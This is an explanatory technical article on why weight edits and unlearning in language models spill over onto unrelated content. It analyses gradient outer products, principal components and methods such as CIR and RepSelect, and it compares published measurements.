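# Separating general capability from targeted content when editing or unlearning in language models

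## How a weight edit spills over onto other content

Model editing changes a trained language model's weights to alter one fact or behaviour. The weights are the numbers set during training, billions of them in most current models. A fact such as the capital of France is spread across many weights. The weights that help produce "Paris" also help produce "Madrid" and much ordinary English, so an edit aimed at one fact tends to disturb other things the model could already do.

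People edit a model's weights either to replace a fact or to remove knowledge. If a country moves its capital, for example, the edited model should give the new name and everything else should stay the same. Removing knowledge without replacing it is called unlearning. Its usual targets are private or copyrighted text that ended up in the training data, and dangerous know-how in models whose weights anyone can download.

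An unlearning run usually uses two sets of text. The forget set contains the content to remove, and the retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before. For example, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) unlearned ten famous people at once, using a forget set of 801 passages about them and a retain set of 658 passages, similar in style and topic, about ten other people.

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a text less probable. GradDiff (gradient difference) does this on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) adapts a method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only the rejected ones. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the internal vectors that the model produces for forget-set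 text towards a random direction. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, mainly replace facts. They look for the few layers that matter most for recalling a fact and rewrite a matrix there.

A model that no longer gives an answer may still have it stored in its weights. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on text that is related to the removed content but different from it, then ask for the removed content again. If the answers come back, the edit had only made them harder to retrieve.

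### One matrix, one token

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The simplest MLP widens the vector with one matrix, typically fourfold, applies a nonlinear function, and narrows the vector again with a second matrix. The MLPs in Llama models have three matrices, but the argument below applies to any single matrix.

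Editing methods mostly target the MLP, because earlier work traced much factual recall to the MLPs in a few middle layers. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual view of this recall as a kind of lookup. The words that name the subject produce a characteristic activation, the key, and the MLP returns a vector, the value, which later shapes the model's answer.

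One such matrix, W, takes an input vector a, called the activation, at a given token and produces the output z = W a. The model then predicts the next token, and a loss measures the error in that prediction. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives for training, gives the output gradient g at the same token. This vector is the derivative of the loss with respect to z, and it points in the direction in which changing z would increase the loss fastest.

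These two vectors completely determine the weight update. If W changes by a small matrix D, the output changes by D a, and the loss changes by about g · (D a), which is the sum of gᵢ Dᵢⱼ aⱼ over all rows i and columns j. The weight in row i and column j therefore affects the loss at the rate gᵢ aⱼ. The matrix of these rates is the outer product of g and a, written g aᵀ or g ⊗ a.

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gradient for a text of n tokens is the sum of n outer products, one per token, and so has rank at most n, which is tiny next to a matrix with thousands of rows. The paper also describes a step on the first MLP matrix as an "imprint", because it adds copies of the incoming activation to the matrix's rows or subtracts them. This largely explains spillover, since the changed matrix will respond differently to anything that resembles that activation.

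### What the update does to another input

To unlearn a fact by gradient ascent, one adds some multiple of g aᵀ to W. Leave the step size out for now and feed the edited matrix a different input x, from a sentence the editor never thought about. Its output changes by

(g aᵀ) x = g (a · x).

The dot product a · x is a single number, so the push on the other sentence is along the same direction g as the push on the target. The input x determines only the size and sign of the push, which is zero when x is at right angles to a.

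Some small numbers help. Let the target fact have the activation (3, 1, 0), and let another fact have (3, 0, 1). The first coordinate might stand for "this sentence asks for a capital", and the remaining two for France and Spain. The update moves the target's output by (3 × 3) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 10 units along g. It moves the other fact's output by (3 × 3) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 9 units. The spillover is 9/10, or 0.9, and all of it passes through the first coordinate. (Take that coordinate out of the update and the other fact would not move at all.)

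Nine of the target's own 10 units also come from the first coordinate. The dot product here squares each coordinate, so a 3 contributes nine times as much as a 1. The edit does make Paris less likely, but mostly by disrupting how the model answers questions about capitals in general.

Moving an output is one thing and harming a prediction is another. Let the other fact have the activation a′ and its own output gradient g′, computed from its own loss. For a small step, its loss changes by g′ · g (a · a′), that is, by (g · g′)(a · a′). If g and g′ are at right angles, the other fact's output moves in a direction to which its loss is indifferent, at least to first order. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors gives the identity on which much of the later work leans:

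cos(g aᵀ, g′ a′ᵀ) = cos(a, a′) × cos(g, g′).

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. To compute it for two matrices, we treat each matrix as a long list of numbers. In the example, both activations have length √10, so cos(a, a′) is also 0.9. If the two output gradients had a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between the updates would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

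For whole texts, the dot product between two updates is the sum of (g · g′)(a · a′) over every pair of tokens, one from each text, so the cosine no longer splits into two factors as it does for single tokens. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this pairwise form to compare training examples without building their full gradients, which saves memory whenever twice the squared text length is smaller than the number of entries in the matrix. The two-factor identity is still a fair guide where a few tokens dominate, and Sondej and colleagues note that most tokens have gradients near zero.

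The optimiser is a more serious limit. Everything above assumes a plain gradient step, but most training runs use Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to that weight's own history and so breaks the outer-product form. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used plain gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model trained with Adam. They report a correlation with the true contributions of only about 0.11, though they report 0.74 for changes in utility. Both figures show a loss of accuracy. This matters here because Sondej and colleagues take plain gradient steps with their own method but ran the methods they compare it with, including GradDiff, NPO and RMU, under a variant of Adam. For those methods, the identity describes the gradient better than it describes the update itself.

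### The capitals measurement

An example with three coordinates doesn't prove anything about a real model, whose activations have thousands. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared weight updates in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and the *RepSelect* paper reports the measurement again. Sondej and Yang computed the update that would make "Paris" less likely in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", then took the cosine between that update and the corresponding one for other sentences.

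| Sentence | Overlap with the France–Paris update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The France–Paris sentence in German | 54% |
| The France–Paris sentence in Spanish | 48% |
| The France–Paris sentence in Russian | 16% |
| The France–Paris sentence in Portuguese | 4% |
| Facts such as "water contains hydrogen" | 7–10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

For a single token and matrix, a product of 0.84 requires both factors to be at least 0.84. This is consistent with the printed slices of the vectors, where the activations look nearly the same for different capitals and the output gradients also look similar, though somewhat less so. Sondej and Yang explain the result by listing ways to make "Paris" less likely. The model could lose the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows the word "is", and nothing in the loss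 steers training toward the first of these.

They also found that the edit doesn't spill over onto false statements. This fits the identity rather well. When two sentences share the prompt and differ only in the answer, the activation at the last prompt token is the same for both, so any fall in overlap at that token must come from the output gradients.

Someone who unlearns a fact presumably wants it gone in every language and wants facts about Spain left alone, yet the overlap with the Madrid fact is about twenty times the overlap with the same fact in Portuguese. Sondej and colleagues attribute the German and Spanish figures to similar small words ("ist" and "es" for "is"). That may be right, but the Portuguese sentence shares both "capital" and "Paris" with the English one and still scores 4%, so similar wording can't fully explain the overlap. With one sentence per language, it is hard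 to say more.

The 84% figure comes from one forward and one backward pass, with no training, so it describes the direction of the first step and not the state of a finished edit. Sondej and Yang write that the edit unlearns Madrid "84% as strongly" as Paris. For a small plain gradient step, the rise in Madrid's loss divided by the rise in Paris's loss equals the cosine times the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, so it is 84% only if the lengths are equal. A real run may also take many steps, with retain-set training pulling the other way, and Madrid could end up much better or much worse than the first step suggests. The figure also covers only one fact in one small model. Still, squaring the cosine gives about 0.7, which means that some 70% of the squared length of the Paris update lies along the Madrid update, so the edit starts in a direction that is not specific to France, even if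 later steps change the result.

### From overlap to actual damage

Several groups have tested whether overlap before an edit correlates with damage after it. The cleanest result is a theorem about linear regression, a much simpler model than a language model. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) delete one data point by gradient ascent and compare the outcome with a model retrained from scratch without that point. To leading order, the extra squared error on a retained point grows with the square of its dot product with the deleted point. This is the spillover identity again, with the dot product squared because the error is squared. They see the same pattern in image classifiers. For example, after they removed the digit 9 from a model of handwritten digits, the digits whose internal representations were closest to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

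Training on the retain set at the same time helps only partly. Dolgova and Stich also analyse a method that trains the model towards random labels on the forget examples. In their idealised setting, adding the full retain set restores the model's behaviour on the retained examples, but nearby inputs in neither set keep an error that depends on how much of each input lies along the forgotten examples.

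Unlearning in language models also does more harm to retained content that is more similar to the forget set. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), unlearning changed the model's outputs more on retained samples that were closer to the forget set in representation space, with change measured by word overlap between the old and new outputs. *GONE* (2026) reports a 10% gap in answer probability between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forget targets and the quarter least similar.

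The evidence on factual edits is more mixed. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, then tested whether related facts changed accordingly. For example, a model edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen should infer that he speaks Arabic. Success correlated with the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and related facts, with a correlation of up to 0.85. High gradient similarity also accompanied some failures. The edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" too, and the gradients of the plain and negated sentences were very similar. But the study found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, which is the case that matters for spillover. It also does not claim a causal link.

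Baser and colleagues reach a different conclusion about bystander facts. They took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact, applied five editing methods to three models, and ranked the pairs by how much the control fact shifted. Gradient cosine correlated moderately with that ranking, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.69. The cosine between the two facts' activations at one middle layer correlated more strongly, between 0.70 and 0.92.

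One plausible reason that half of the identity predicts shifts better than the whole is that Baser and colleagues measure the size of a shift and ignore its sign. The size of the push on another input depends on a · x alone, while the output gradients matter for whether that push helps or hurts the other fact. The signed measure that Qin and colleagues used for bystander facts combines the size of the push with its effect. The correlations may also be somewhat inflated, since the 1,000 pairs were selected to cover a wide range of shifts rather than drawn at random.

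Overlap is sometimes useful. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) treats a high cosine similarity between two facts' keys as a sign that an edit to one fact will carry over to the other. This is useful when the second fact should change too, but harmful otherwise. Without any overlap, an edit would work for one exact sentence and fail on its paraphrases.

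### Variance, principal components and the SVD

In the worked example, the shared part was easy to spot because it had its own coordinate. In real activations, a single coordinate usually helps encode several things at once, so what two facts share lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates, and finding that direction takes a little statistics.

The variance of a large set of activations along a given direction is their average squared distance from the mean, measured along that direction. The covariance matrix captures this for every direction. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The top components account for most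 of the variation, and there are many others along which the activations hardly vary.

The top component depends on the text one collects. With only the two activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), the mean is (3, 0.5, 0.5), and all the variance lies along (0, 1, −1), the direction that distinguishes France from Spain. The shared first coordinate is 3 in both activations, so it has no variance and appears only in the mean. If one adds activations from plenty of text unrelated to capitals, where the first coordinate is near 0, that coordinate becomes the top component. Sondej and Yang treat the mean as a separate "0th" component.

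The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of outer products, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each product has an output direction, an input direction and a strength called the singular value. If the matrix's rows are activations with the mean subtracted, the input directions are the principal components, and the squared singular values are proportional to the variances along them. A weight update is a sum of products g aᵀ, so its SVD gives the strongest directions on both the activation side and the gradient side.

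## Finding the shared directions with principal components

Systems such as word2vec and GloVe represent each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers, with similar vectors for words that are used similarly. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that nearly all of these vectors share a few directions. It subtracted the average vector from every word's vector and then removed the top few principal components. The resulting vectors did better than the originals on word similarity, analogies and text classification, in several languages.

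A component can have high variance but carry little useful information. Word vectors share a large mean, and *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (2017) reports that most of their remaining squared length lies in a subspace of about eight dimensions, which affects all the vectors in the same way. The cosine between two words adds up their agreement along every component, so a few strong shared components make any two words look alike. The differences between "Paris" and "Madrid" are in the weaker components. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) suggests that the leading components may encode word frequency, which has little to do with meaning.

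The spillover from a weight edit also depends on a dot product, a · x, so a few strong directions should account for much of it too. Sondej and Yang based an unlearning method called CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) on this idea. It would be impractical to list by hand everything an edit should leave alone, so they use frequency to identify it. A direction common to many training texts probably isn't specific to the fact they want to remove.

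### Which vectors to collect

RepSelect takes a different route to the same directions, and so does a method from a second research group. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, leave the top components out when they compute the unlearning loss. The three methods make these choices:

| Choice | Sondej and Yang | Sondej and colleagues (RepSelect) | Xiao and colleagues |
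|---|---|---|---|
| What they decompose | MLP inputs and output gradients | The summed weight gradient of each MLP matrix | MLP outputs, or hidden states for one of their losses |
| Text | Forget set | Forget set; they now recommend the retain set | Forget set |
| Mean | A component of its own | No special treatment | A component of its own |
| Number of directions | 24 for activations, 36 for gradients | 512 on each side | 8 or 32, including the mean |
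| When they compute them | After every pass through the forget set | Once | Once, before unlearning |

CIR and RepSelect work only on MLPs and use separate components for each module. In Llama models, two of the three MLP matrices receive the same input, so they share one set of activation components but need separate components for their output gradients.

The choice of layers also matters. Sondej and Yang tried unlearning in five bands of layers in a 32-layer Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. After a relearning test, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 37% for layers 6 to 12 and between 41% and 48% for the other bands. Lower accuracy is better, and guessing gives 25%.

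How frequent a concept is depends on which text is counted. In a forget set about many capitals, every sentence involves the concept of a capital but only a few involve France, so "capital" ends up in the mean or near the top components and "France" further down, as intended. But if the forget set were only about France, France would be common too. Sondej and Yang got their best results from components of the forget set, which also saves computation because the unlearning run already produces those activations. They warn that the assumption may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations can be common across training texts.

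Later results partly support that worry. Sondej and colleagues compared components from the forget set with those from the retain set. When they shrank the top components strongly, the retain set gave better results in all three of their models for two harmful tendencies and for facts about famous people. On hazardous knowledge, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the forget set. The result for famous people fits the pattern too, because the passages in that forget set repeatedly mention the same few names. With milder shrinking, the forget set tended to do better, so the best choice of text also depends on how the components are used.

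### Why the first token is a problem

Tokens do not all count equally, because the first token of a text (often a special marker that opens every text) behaves unlike the others. In many models, a few coordinates of its vector are enormous and nearly constant. These are known as massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which the first token's vector is abruptly longer and points in almost the same direction whatever the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that these near-constant vectors persist across layers and in effect work as extra parameters of the model.

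PCA is sensitive to this because variance depends on squared lengths. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens, the first token always has the same vector of length 50, and the other tokens have vectors of length 1 scattered evenly around zero. The first token then accounts for about 99% of the total variance, all of it along one direction. Centring doesn't help much, because the large vector appears at only one position in 20 and so is still far from the mean. Something similar seems to happen in real models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations on the first token are the main reason middle-layer representations concentrate in a few dominant directions.

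MLP inputs are less affected than this example suggests. Llama models rescale each vector to a standard length before the first two MLP matrices, so the first token contributes a vector of ordinary size. In the example, the first token's constant direction would still account for about 5% of the variance, which is probably enough to put it among the top components.

Gradients show a similar effect. Later tokens can draw information from earlier ones but not the reverse, and many of them attend heavily to the first token. The first token therefore receives gradients from all of those later positions, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) calls this a "gradient sink".

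Sondej and Yang leave the beginning-of-sequence token out of their unlearning loss because a change at that position would disrupt every text, including harmless ones. The argument for leaving it out of the PCA is weaker. A direction that comes only from this token would take the place of a shared direction, which matters if one removes two components but hardly matters if one removes 512. Xiao and colleagues collected activations at every position.

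### Centring, decomposing and counting

The next step is to subtract the mean and find the principal components of what remains. These components don't capture what all the activations share, because that was subtracted with the mean, so CIR removes the direction of the mean first and then the principal components.

Xiao and colleagues compared their usual procedure, which treats the mean as a separate component, with PCA that ignores the mean and with an SVD of the uncentred vectors, in which the mean and the main directions of variation can blend. On hazardous biology, accuracy after a relearning test was 26% with the usual procedure, 29% with the uncentred SVD, and 35% with the mean ignored. On cybersecurity, accuracy was between 31% and 32% for all three. The biology difference is based on very little data, since the test has only about 29 questions (a held-out fifth of 144). Still, treating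 the mean separately takes almost no extra computation, and it follows from the geometry.

A full SVD of N vectors with d coordinates takes on the order of N d² operations. Xiao and colleagues use randomised SVD, which multiplies the data by a small number of random vectors to find the subspace containing most of the variance, then decomposes only that part. Finding K components this way takes roughly N d K operations, or about 128 times fewer with 4,096 coordinates and 32 components.

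Results are not very sensitive to the number of components. In CIR, they hardly changed between 12 and 48 components on either side, but removing the mean alone worked poorly, and the first few activation components made the largest difference. Xiao and colleagues got similar results with 4 to 32 directions, but with 2, accuracy on biology after relearning was much higher, at 37%. RepSelect kept improving up to 128 components, then levelled off up to 1,024. It may need more components because it shrinks most of them only partly, while the other two methods remove them completely.

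### Output gradients and the weight-gradient shortcut

The same steps work for output gradients. Activation components show what the texts have in common as the model processes them, while gradient components show which changes to a module's output would most often reduce the loss.

Part of the gradient is the same for almost any fact. When gradient ascent makes "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", it also raises the score of every alternative in proportion to that alternative's existing probability. Many of the likely alternatives ("the", "a", "located") are the same after "The capital of Spain is", so the two facts share that part of the gradient. An edit along the shared part mostly changes how the model continues such sentences in general. Sondej and colleagues similarly describe the top gradient components as the directions that backpropagation most commonly identifies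 as disruptive to the model's output.

Sondej and Yang needed up to 48 GB of memory to store all these vectors. One could keep a running covariance matrix instead, but the last MLP matrix in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes inputs with 14,336 coordinates, so their covariance matrix has about 206 million entries, compared with 59 million in the weight matrix itself.

RepSelect avoids both costs by decomposing something that training computes anyway. It adds up the weight gradient over the whole forget set without applying it, which gives G = Σ gₜ aₜᵀ, summed over all tokens t. One SVD of G then yields directions for both sides. The input directions are the eigenvectors of GᵀG, which expands to

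GᵀG = Σₛ Σₜ (gₛ · gₜ) aₛ aₜᵀ.

This matrix pairs the activations of different tokens and weights each pair by how closely their output gradients align, whereas an ordinary covariance matrix pairs each activation only with itself. Tokens with near-zero gradients contribute almost nothing. The output directions come from G Gᵀ in the same way, with activations and gradients swapped.

The France and Spain activations, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), show what the weighting does. Suppose each has an output gradient of length 1. If the two gradients are identical, the sum has a single input direction, (6, 1, 1), which is mostly the shared coordinate. If they are at right angles, the first direction is (6, 1, 1), with a singular value of about 4.4, and the second is (0, 1, −1), which separates the two countries and has a singular value of 1. If they are opposite, the shared coordinate cancels and only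 (0, 1, −1) is left.

So the shortcut doesn't reproduce PCA. It can find a shared direction that centred PCA would subtract with the mean, but it can miss a direction along which the gradients cancel. Missing that direction does no harm in RepSelect because the method makes one update from the whole forget set, so anything that cancels in G is also absent from the update.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 input directions from the weight gradient overlap 65% with the top 50 from activation PCA. By the usual measure, where 100% means the two sets span the same subspace, two random sets of 50 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap about 1%. Sondej and colleagues also tracked the activation covariance explicitly, but this worked no better than the shortcut. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, they stack all the MLPs' matrices and decompose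 them together.

### What the components contain

In every model these groups measured, a small number of components account for a large share of the variance, though the size of that share depends on the measurement. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten components of the forget-set MLP inputs account for 19% of the variance, about 80 times what they would if variance were spread evenly across all 4,096 directions. The top 400 account for about 65%. In Qwen3.5-9B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, the figures are 24% and about 70%.

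Xiao and colleagues report a much steeper curve, with the first few components capturing the vast majority of the variance. They measured MLP outputs, while Sondej and colleagues measured inputs. They also included the first token, which may have steepened the curve in the layers that produce massive activations. In Sondej and colleagues' results, a third of the variance lies outside the top 400 components, which leaves plenty of room for details about individual facts.

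Researchers can interpret a component using a technique called the logit lens. A language model's last matrix has one row per token, and the dot product of each row with the final vector gives that token's score. Researchers replace the final vector with the component and look at which tokens score highest and lowest.

Sondej and colleagues did this for the activation components of Llama-3.2-3B. In the first layer, "the", "a" and "in" score highest on one top component of the biology forget set, and topic words such as "viral" score lowest. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the lowest-scoring words are as informative as the highest-scoring ones. This direction seems to separate function words from topic words. In middle layers, top components decode to broad topic words, such as "virus" and "protein" for biology or "attack" for cybersecurity. The component with index 399 decodes to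 "Hend", "avage" and "complement" in one layer and "underlying", "intent" and "umble" in another, which look like noise.

A component that the logit lens can't read may still be meaningful or harmful. The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and "the capital of France" has no token of its own. It also applies a matrix trained for final-layer vectors to vectors from much earlier layers, where the encoding may differ. The inputs to the last MLP matrix don't have the right number of coordinates to be multiplied by the lens's matrix. Sondej and colleagues call the method uninformative for their low-variance components.

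They therefore tried a second way of interpreting the components, which ranks forget-set sentences by how far the last token's vector extends along each one. By their account, top components respond most to sentences on broad themes of the field, and low ones to sentences with niche details that would rarely appear elsewhere. They used the same component numbers for both subjects and both models, so they could not pick the best examples for each. But in Qwen3-8B, the second and third components respond to sentences at least as technical as those for index 399, so the contrast is less clean than they describe. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on three sentences per component, all judged by eye. Comparing how much retain-set text varies along the same directions gives firmer evidence.

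The vocabulary readings of output gradients come from single edits. Katz and colleagues took the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", which GPT-2 XL continues with "Barcelona", and computed the gradients for changing the answer to "Paris". At most layers, the gradient vectors for the second MLP matrix decode to "Paris", and those for the first matrix also reflect the model's intermediate predictions. In this example, the output gradient mostly encodes the new answer, which an editor would want to keep. The components shared by many gradients could look different.

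### How stable the directions are

With few tokens, PCA estimates the top components reasonably well and the low ones badly. After centring, a thousand tokens can show variance along at most 999 directions, so in a 4,096-dimensional space at least 3,097 directions would seem unused just because the sample is small. Directions with nearly equal variance are also hard to tell apart, because a slightly different sample will mix them differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of variance per component falls only from about 0.09% for ranks 101 to 300 to about 0.05% for ranks 301 to 400. Components near rank 400 therefore have almost the same variance as their neighbours. Another sample might well give a different direction at index 399, which is one more reason not to read much into what that direction decodes to.

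RepSelect computes only the top principal components and treats everything outside them as a single remainder. This is enough to filter an update, and it avoids poor estimates of the individual low components.

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by fitting PCA to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their cybersecurity forget set. The variance curves were almost identical, which shows that the concentration of variance in a few components isn't an artefact of small samples. However, the curves can stay the same even if the component directions change. At every sample size, unlearning and relearning also changed mainly the top components, which is better evidence that the top of the ranking is stable.

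The components also change as the weights change, so CIR recomputes them after each pass through the forget set. Its first pass only collects vectors, and the weights start to change in the second. RepSelect avoids this problem by making a single update. Xiao and colleagues keep the original model's components throughout, which is simpler but assumes that the directions stay the same during unlearning.

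A larger shift comes from behaviour that the model normally suppresses. If a model rarely flatters users, running it on flattering text may not activate whatever produces flattery, in which case the gradients will target something else. Sondej and colleagues therefore first bring out the behaviour with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small add-on matrices while the original weights stay fixed. They train this adapter for one pass over the forget set, compute the weight gradient with it switched on, and then discard it.

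In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 input directions found with the adapter overlap only 44 to 52% with those found without it. Most changes to the adapter have a smaller effect. The overlap with the default version is 90 to 93% with a different random seed, 88 to 92% with a different adapter size, and 77 to 88% with training two to four times as long. Tripling the learning rate made training diverge and left almost no overlap.

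The practical effect of an overlap of about half varies. The adapter shifts the directions by nearly the same amount on hazardous biology and on flattery. Yet leaving it out made no real difference to unlearning hazardous knowledge, which the model shows by default, while it removed between 14% and 66% of the gain on flattery, animal abuse and facts about famous people. Some of that loss may arise because the adapter also changes the gradient that RepSelect filters and applies.

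## Testing whether a shared direction carries general capability

RepSelect and similar methods treat the top principal components as directions that a model's general abilities depend on. PCA alone can't confirm this, because it measures how much activations vary along a direction, not how the model uses them. Better evidence comes from changing activations or weights along chosen directions, comparing how different texts vary along the same components, and confining an unlearning update to a few components at a time.

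### Variance is only half of importance

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, writes the importance of a direction as a product:

importance = variance × sensitivity.

Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when the activation moves a fixed distance along that direction. A direction with a huge variance may hardly matter if later layers ignore it, and one with a tiny variance may matter a great deal if later layers amplify it. (Curvature, which measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, takes both factors into account.)

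Salfati tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer, has 768 coordinates. In layers 3 to 8, the top eight principal components hold about 95% of the variance. Keeping only those eight raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 components, which hold about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was 145. The model evidently relies on directions with very little variance. The test never removes the top eight components, so it doesn't show that they are unimportant.

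Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer, and that deleting the variation along both did not hurt the model's performance. Quemy also pushed the activations a fixed distance along various directions and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average change was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. Salfati, by contrast, found that the model was about equally sensitive along all 768 directions. Quemy pushed only at the final layer, which may explain the difference, but neither study found the model especially sensitive to changes along the top directions.

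Quemy deleted the variation along a direction but left the average activation in place, so the direction was not fully removed. Setting GPT-2's massive activations to zero removes their average too, and this destroys the model. Similarly, a weight edit along a direction with almost no variance can still disturb every token if the average activation extends along that direction. This is another reason to treat the mean as a separate component.

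GPT-2 is also an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, variance is spread more widely, and the directions with the most variance are roughly the ones that matter most for the output. Concentration also varies between layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one component holds over 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M, compared with 4 to 5% in untrained copies of the same model. After the final normalisation, which rescales each vector, that component's share is only 6%. The MLP inputs in Llama models, which are rescaled in a similar way, are also far less concentrated than GPT-2's final layer. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that variance can be a bad guide to how much a direction matters for the output, but it doesn't show that this is true of the components that unlearning methods use.

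Some evidence supports using variance as a guide to which directions are useful. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that, for nearly every model and task, the single coordinates of sentence representations with more variance were also better at solving the task on their own. This shows that task information can be read from these coordinates, but not that the model relies on it.

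Models also need many of their low-variance directions. In all six of Quemy's models, keeping perplexity within 5% of normal required between 70% and 90% of the available directions, mostly because of rare words. The typical rare token in GPT-2 needed more than 128 directions, compared with 8 for the typical common token.

### The same components on different texts

If the top components of a forget set support general capability, ordinary text should vary along them too. Sondej and colleagues measured this at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. They took the principal components of the MLP inputs on their hazardous-biology forget set, then computed the share of variance those components explain in the forget set and in a retain set of biology web pages. The last row and last column below are calculated from their figures.

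| Rank of component | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Forget/retain ratio | Retain share per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.29% | 4.52% | 4.3 | 0.45% |
| 11–30 | 9.35% | 3.57% | 2.6 | 0.18% |
| 31–100 | 13.98% | 6.33% | 2.2 | 0.09% |
| 101–300 | 17.22% | 9.82% | 1.8 | 0.05% |
| 301–400 | 5.03% | 3.60% | 1.4 | 0.04% |
| Beyond 400 | 35.13% | 72.16% | 0.5 | 0.02% |

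Sondej and colleagues conclude that the top components are "shared" and the low ones "forget-specific". The evidence supports the first claim. If retain variance were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, each would hold 0.024% of it, but a typical top-ten component holds more than 18 times that share. General text also varies along these directions. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the top ten forget components at layer 9 hold 27.7% of the variance on the forget set, 14.7% on the retain set and 11.5% on Wikipedia articles. In the first layer, the figures are almost equal, at 18.6%, 18.5% and 16.7%.

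The second half is harder to defend. The ratio is highest for the top components and falls steadily down the table, so by this measure the top components are the most specific to the forget topic. Beyond rank 400, the retain text has about twice the forget text's share of variance, so those components are more specific to the retain text.

Other measurements in the same paper agree with the ratios. Across three models, forget sentences extended 1.06 to 2.2 times as far as retain sentences along the ten highest-variance components, but only 0.33 to 0.88 times as far along the ten lowest-variance components analysed. Alongside these results, the paper says that RepSelect suppresses directions that "broadly distinguish forget from retain data". That is hard to reconcile with calling those directions shared and the rest specific.

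A component can be both shared and specific. It is shared if the retain text uses it at all, and specific if the forget text uses it more. If the forget set is about capitals and the retain set is about geography in general, a direction for "capital city" would vary more in the forget set. Its variance ratio would be high, yet an edit along it would still damage ordinary geography. The direction is specific to a topic but not to any one fact. Because the variance ratio compares two topics, it can't separate a fact about Paris from one about Madrid. The example sentences that Sondej and colleagues list for each component do bear on single facts, but they are much weaker evidence.

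The ratios need some caution because PCA picks the top components to capture as much forget variance as possible. These components will therefore tend to explain a larger share of the forget variance than of the retain variance, whatever the retain text is. Since both columns add up to 100%, a ratio above 1 for the top components forces a ratio below 1 further down. Fitting the components to the retain set instead would be a useful check, because the ratios might reverse. Differences in style may also affect the ratios, since the forget set consists of short generated sentences and the retain set consists of web pages.

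The table does support the claim that editing a low-variance component changes the output on retain text less than an edit of the same size to a top component. An edit g vᵀ, where v is a component of length 1, changes the output for an input x by g (v · x). Apart from the contribution of the mean, the average squared change on retain text is the retain variance along v times the squared length of g. Moving an edit of fixed size from a typical top-ten component to one at ranks 301 to 400 therefore cuts the average squared change by a factor of about 13.

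That doesn't yet make it a good place to edit. The same move cuts the squared effect on forget text by a factor of about 38, because forget variance falls even faster than retain variance. Finding which components give the most unlearning for a given amount of damage requires an actual unlearning run, not just the table.

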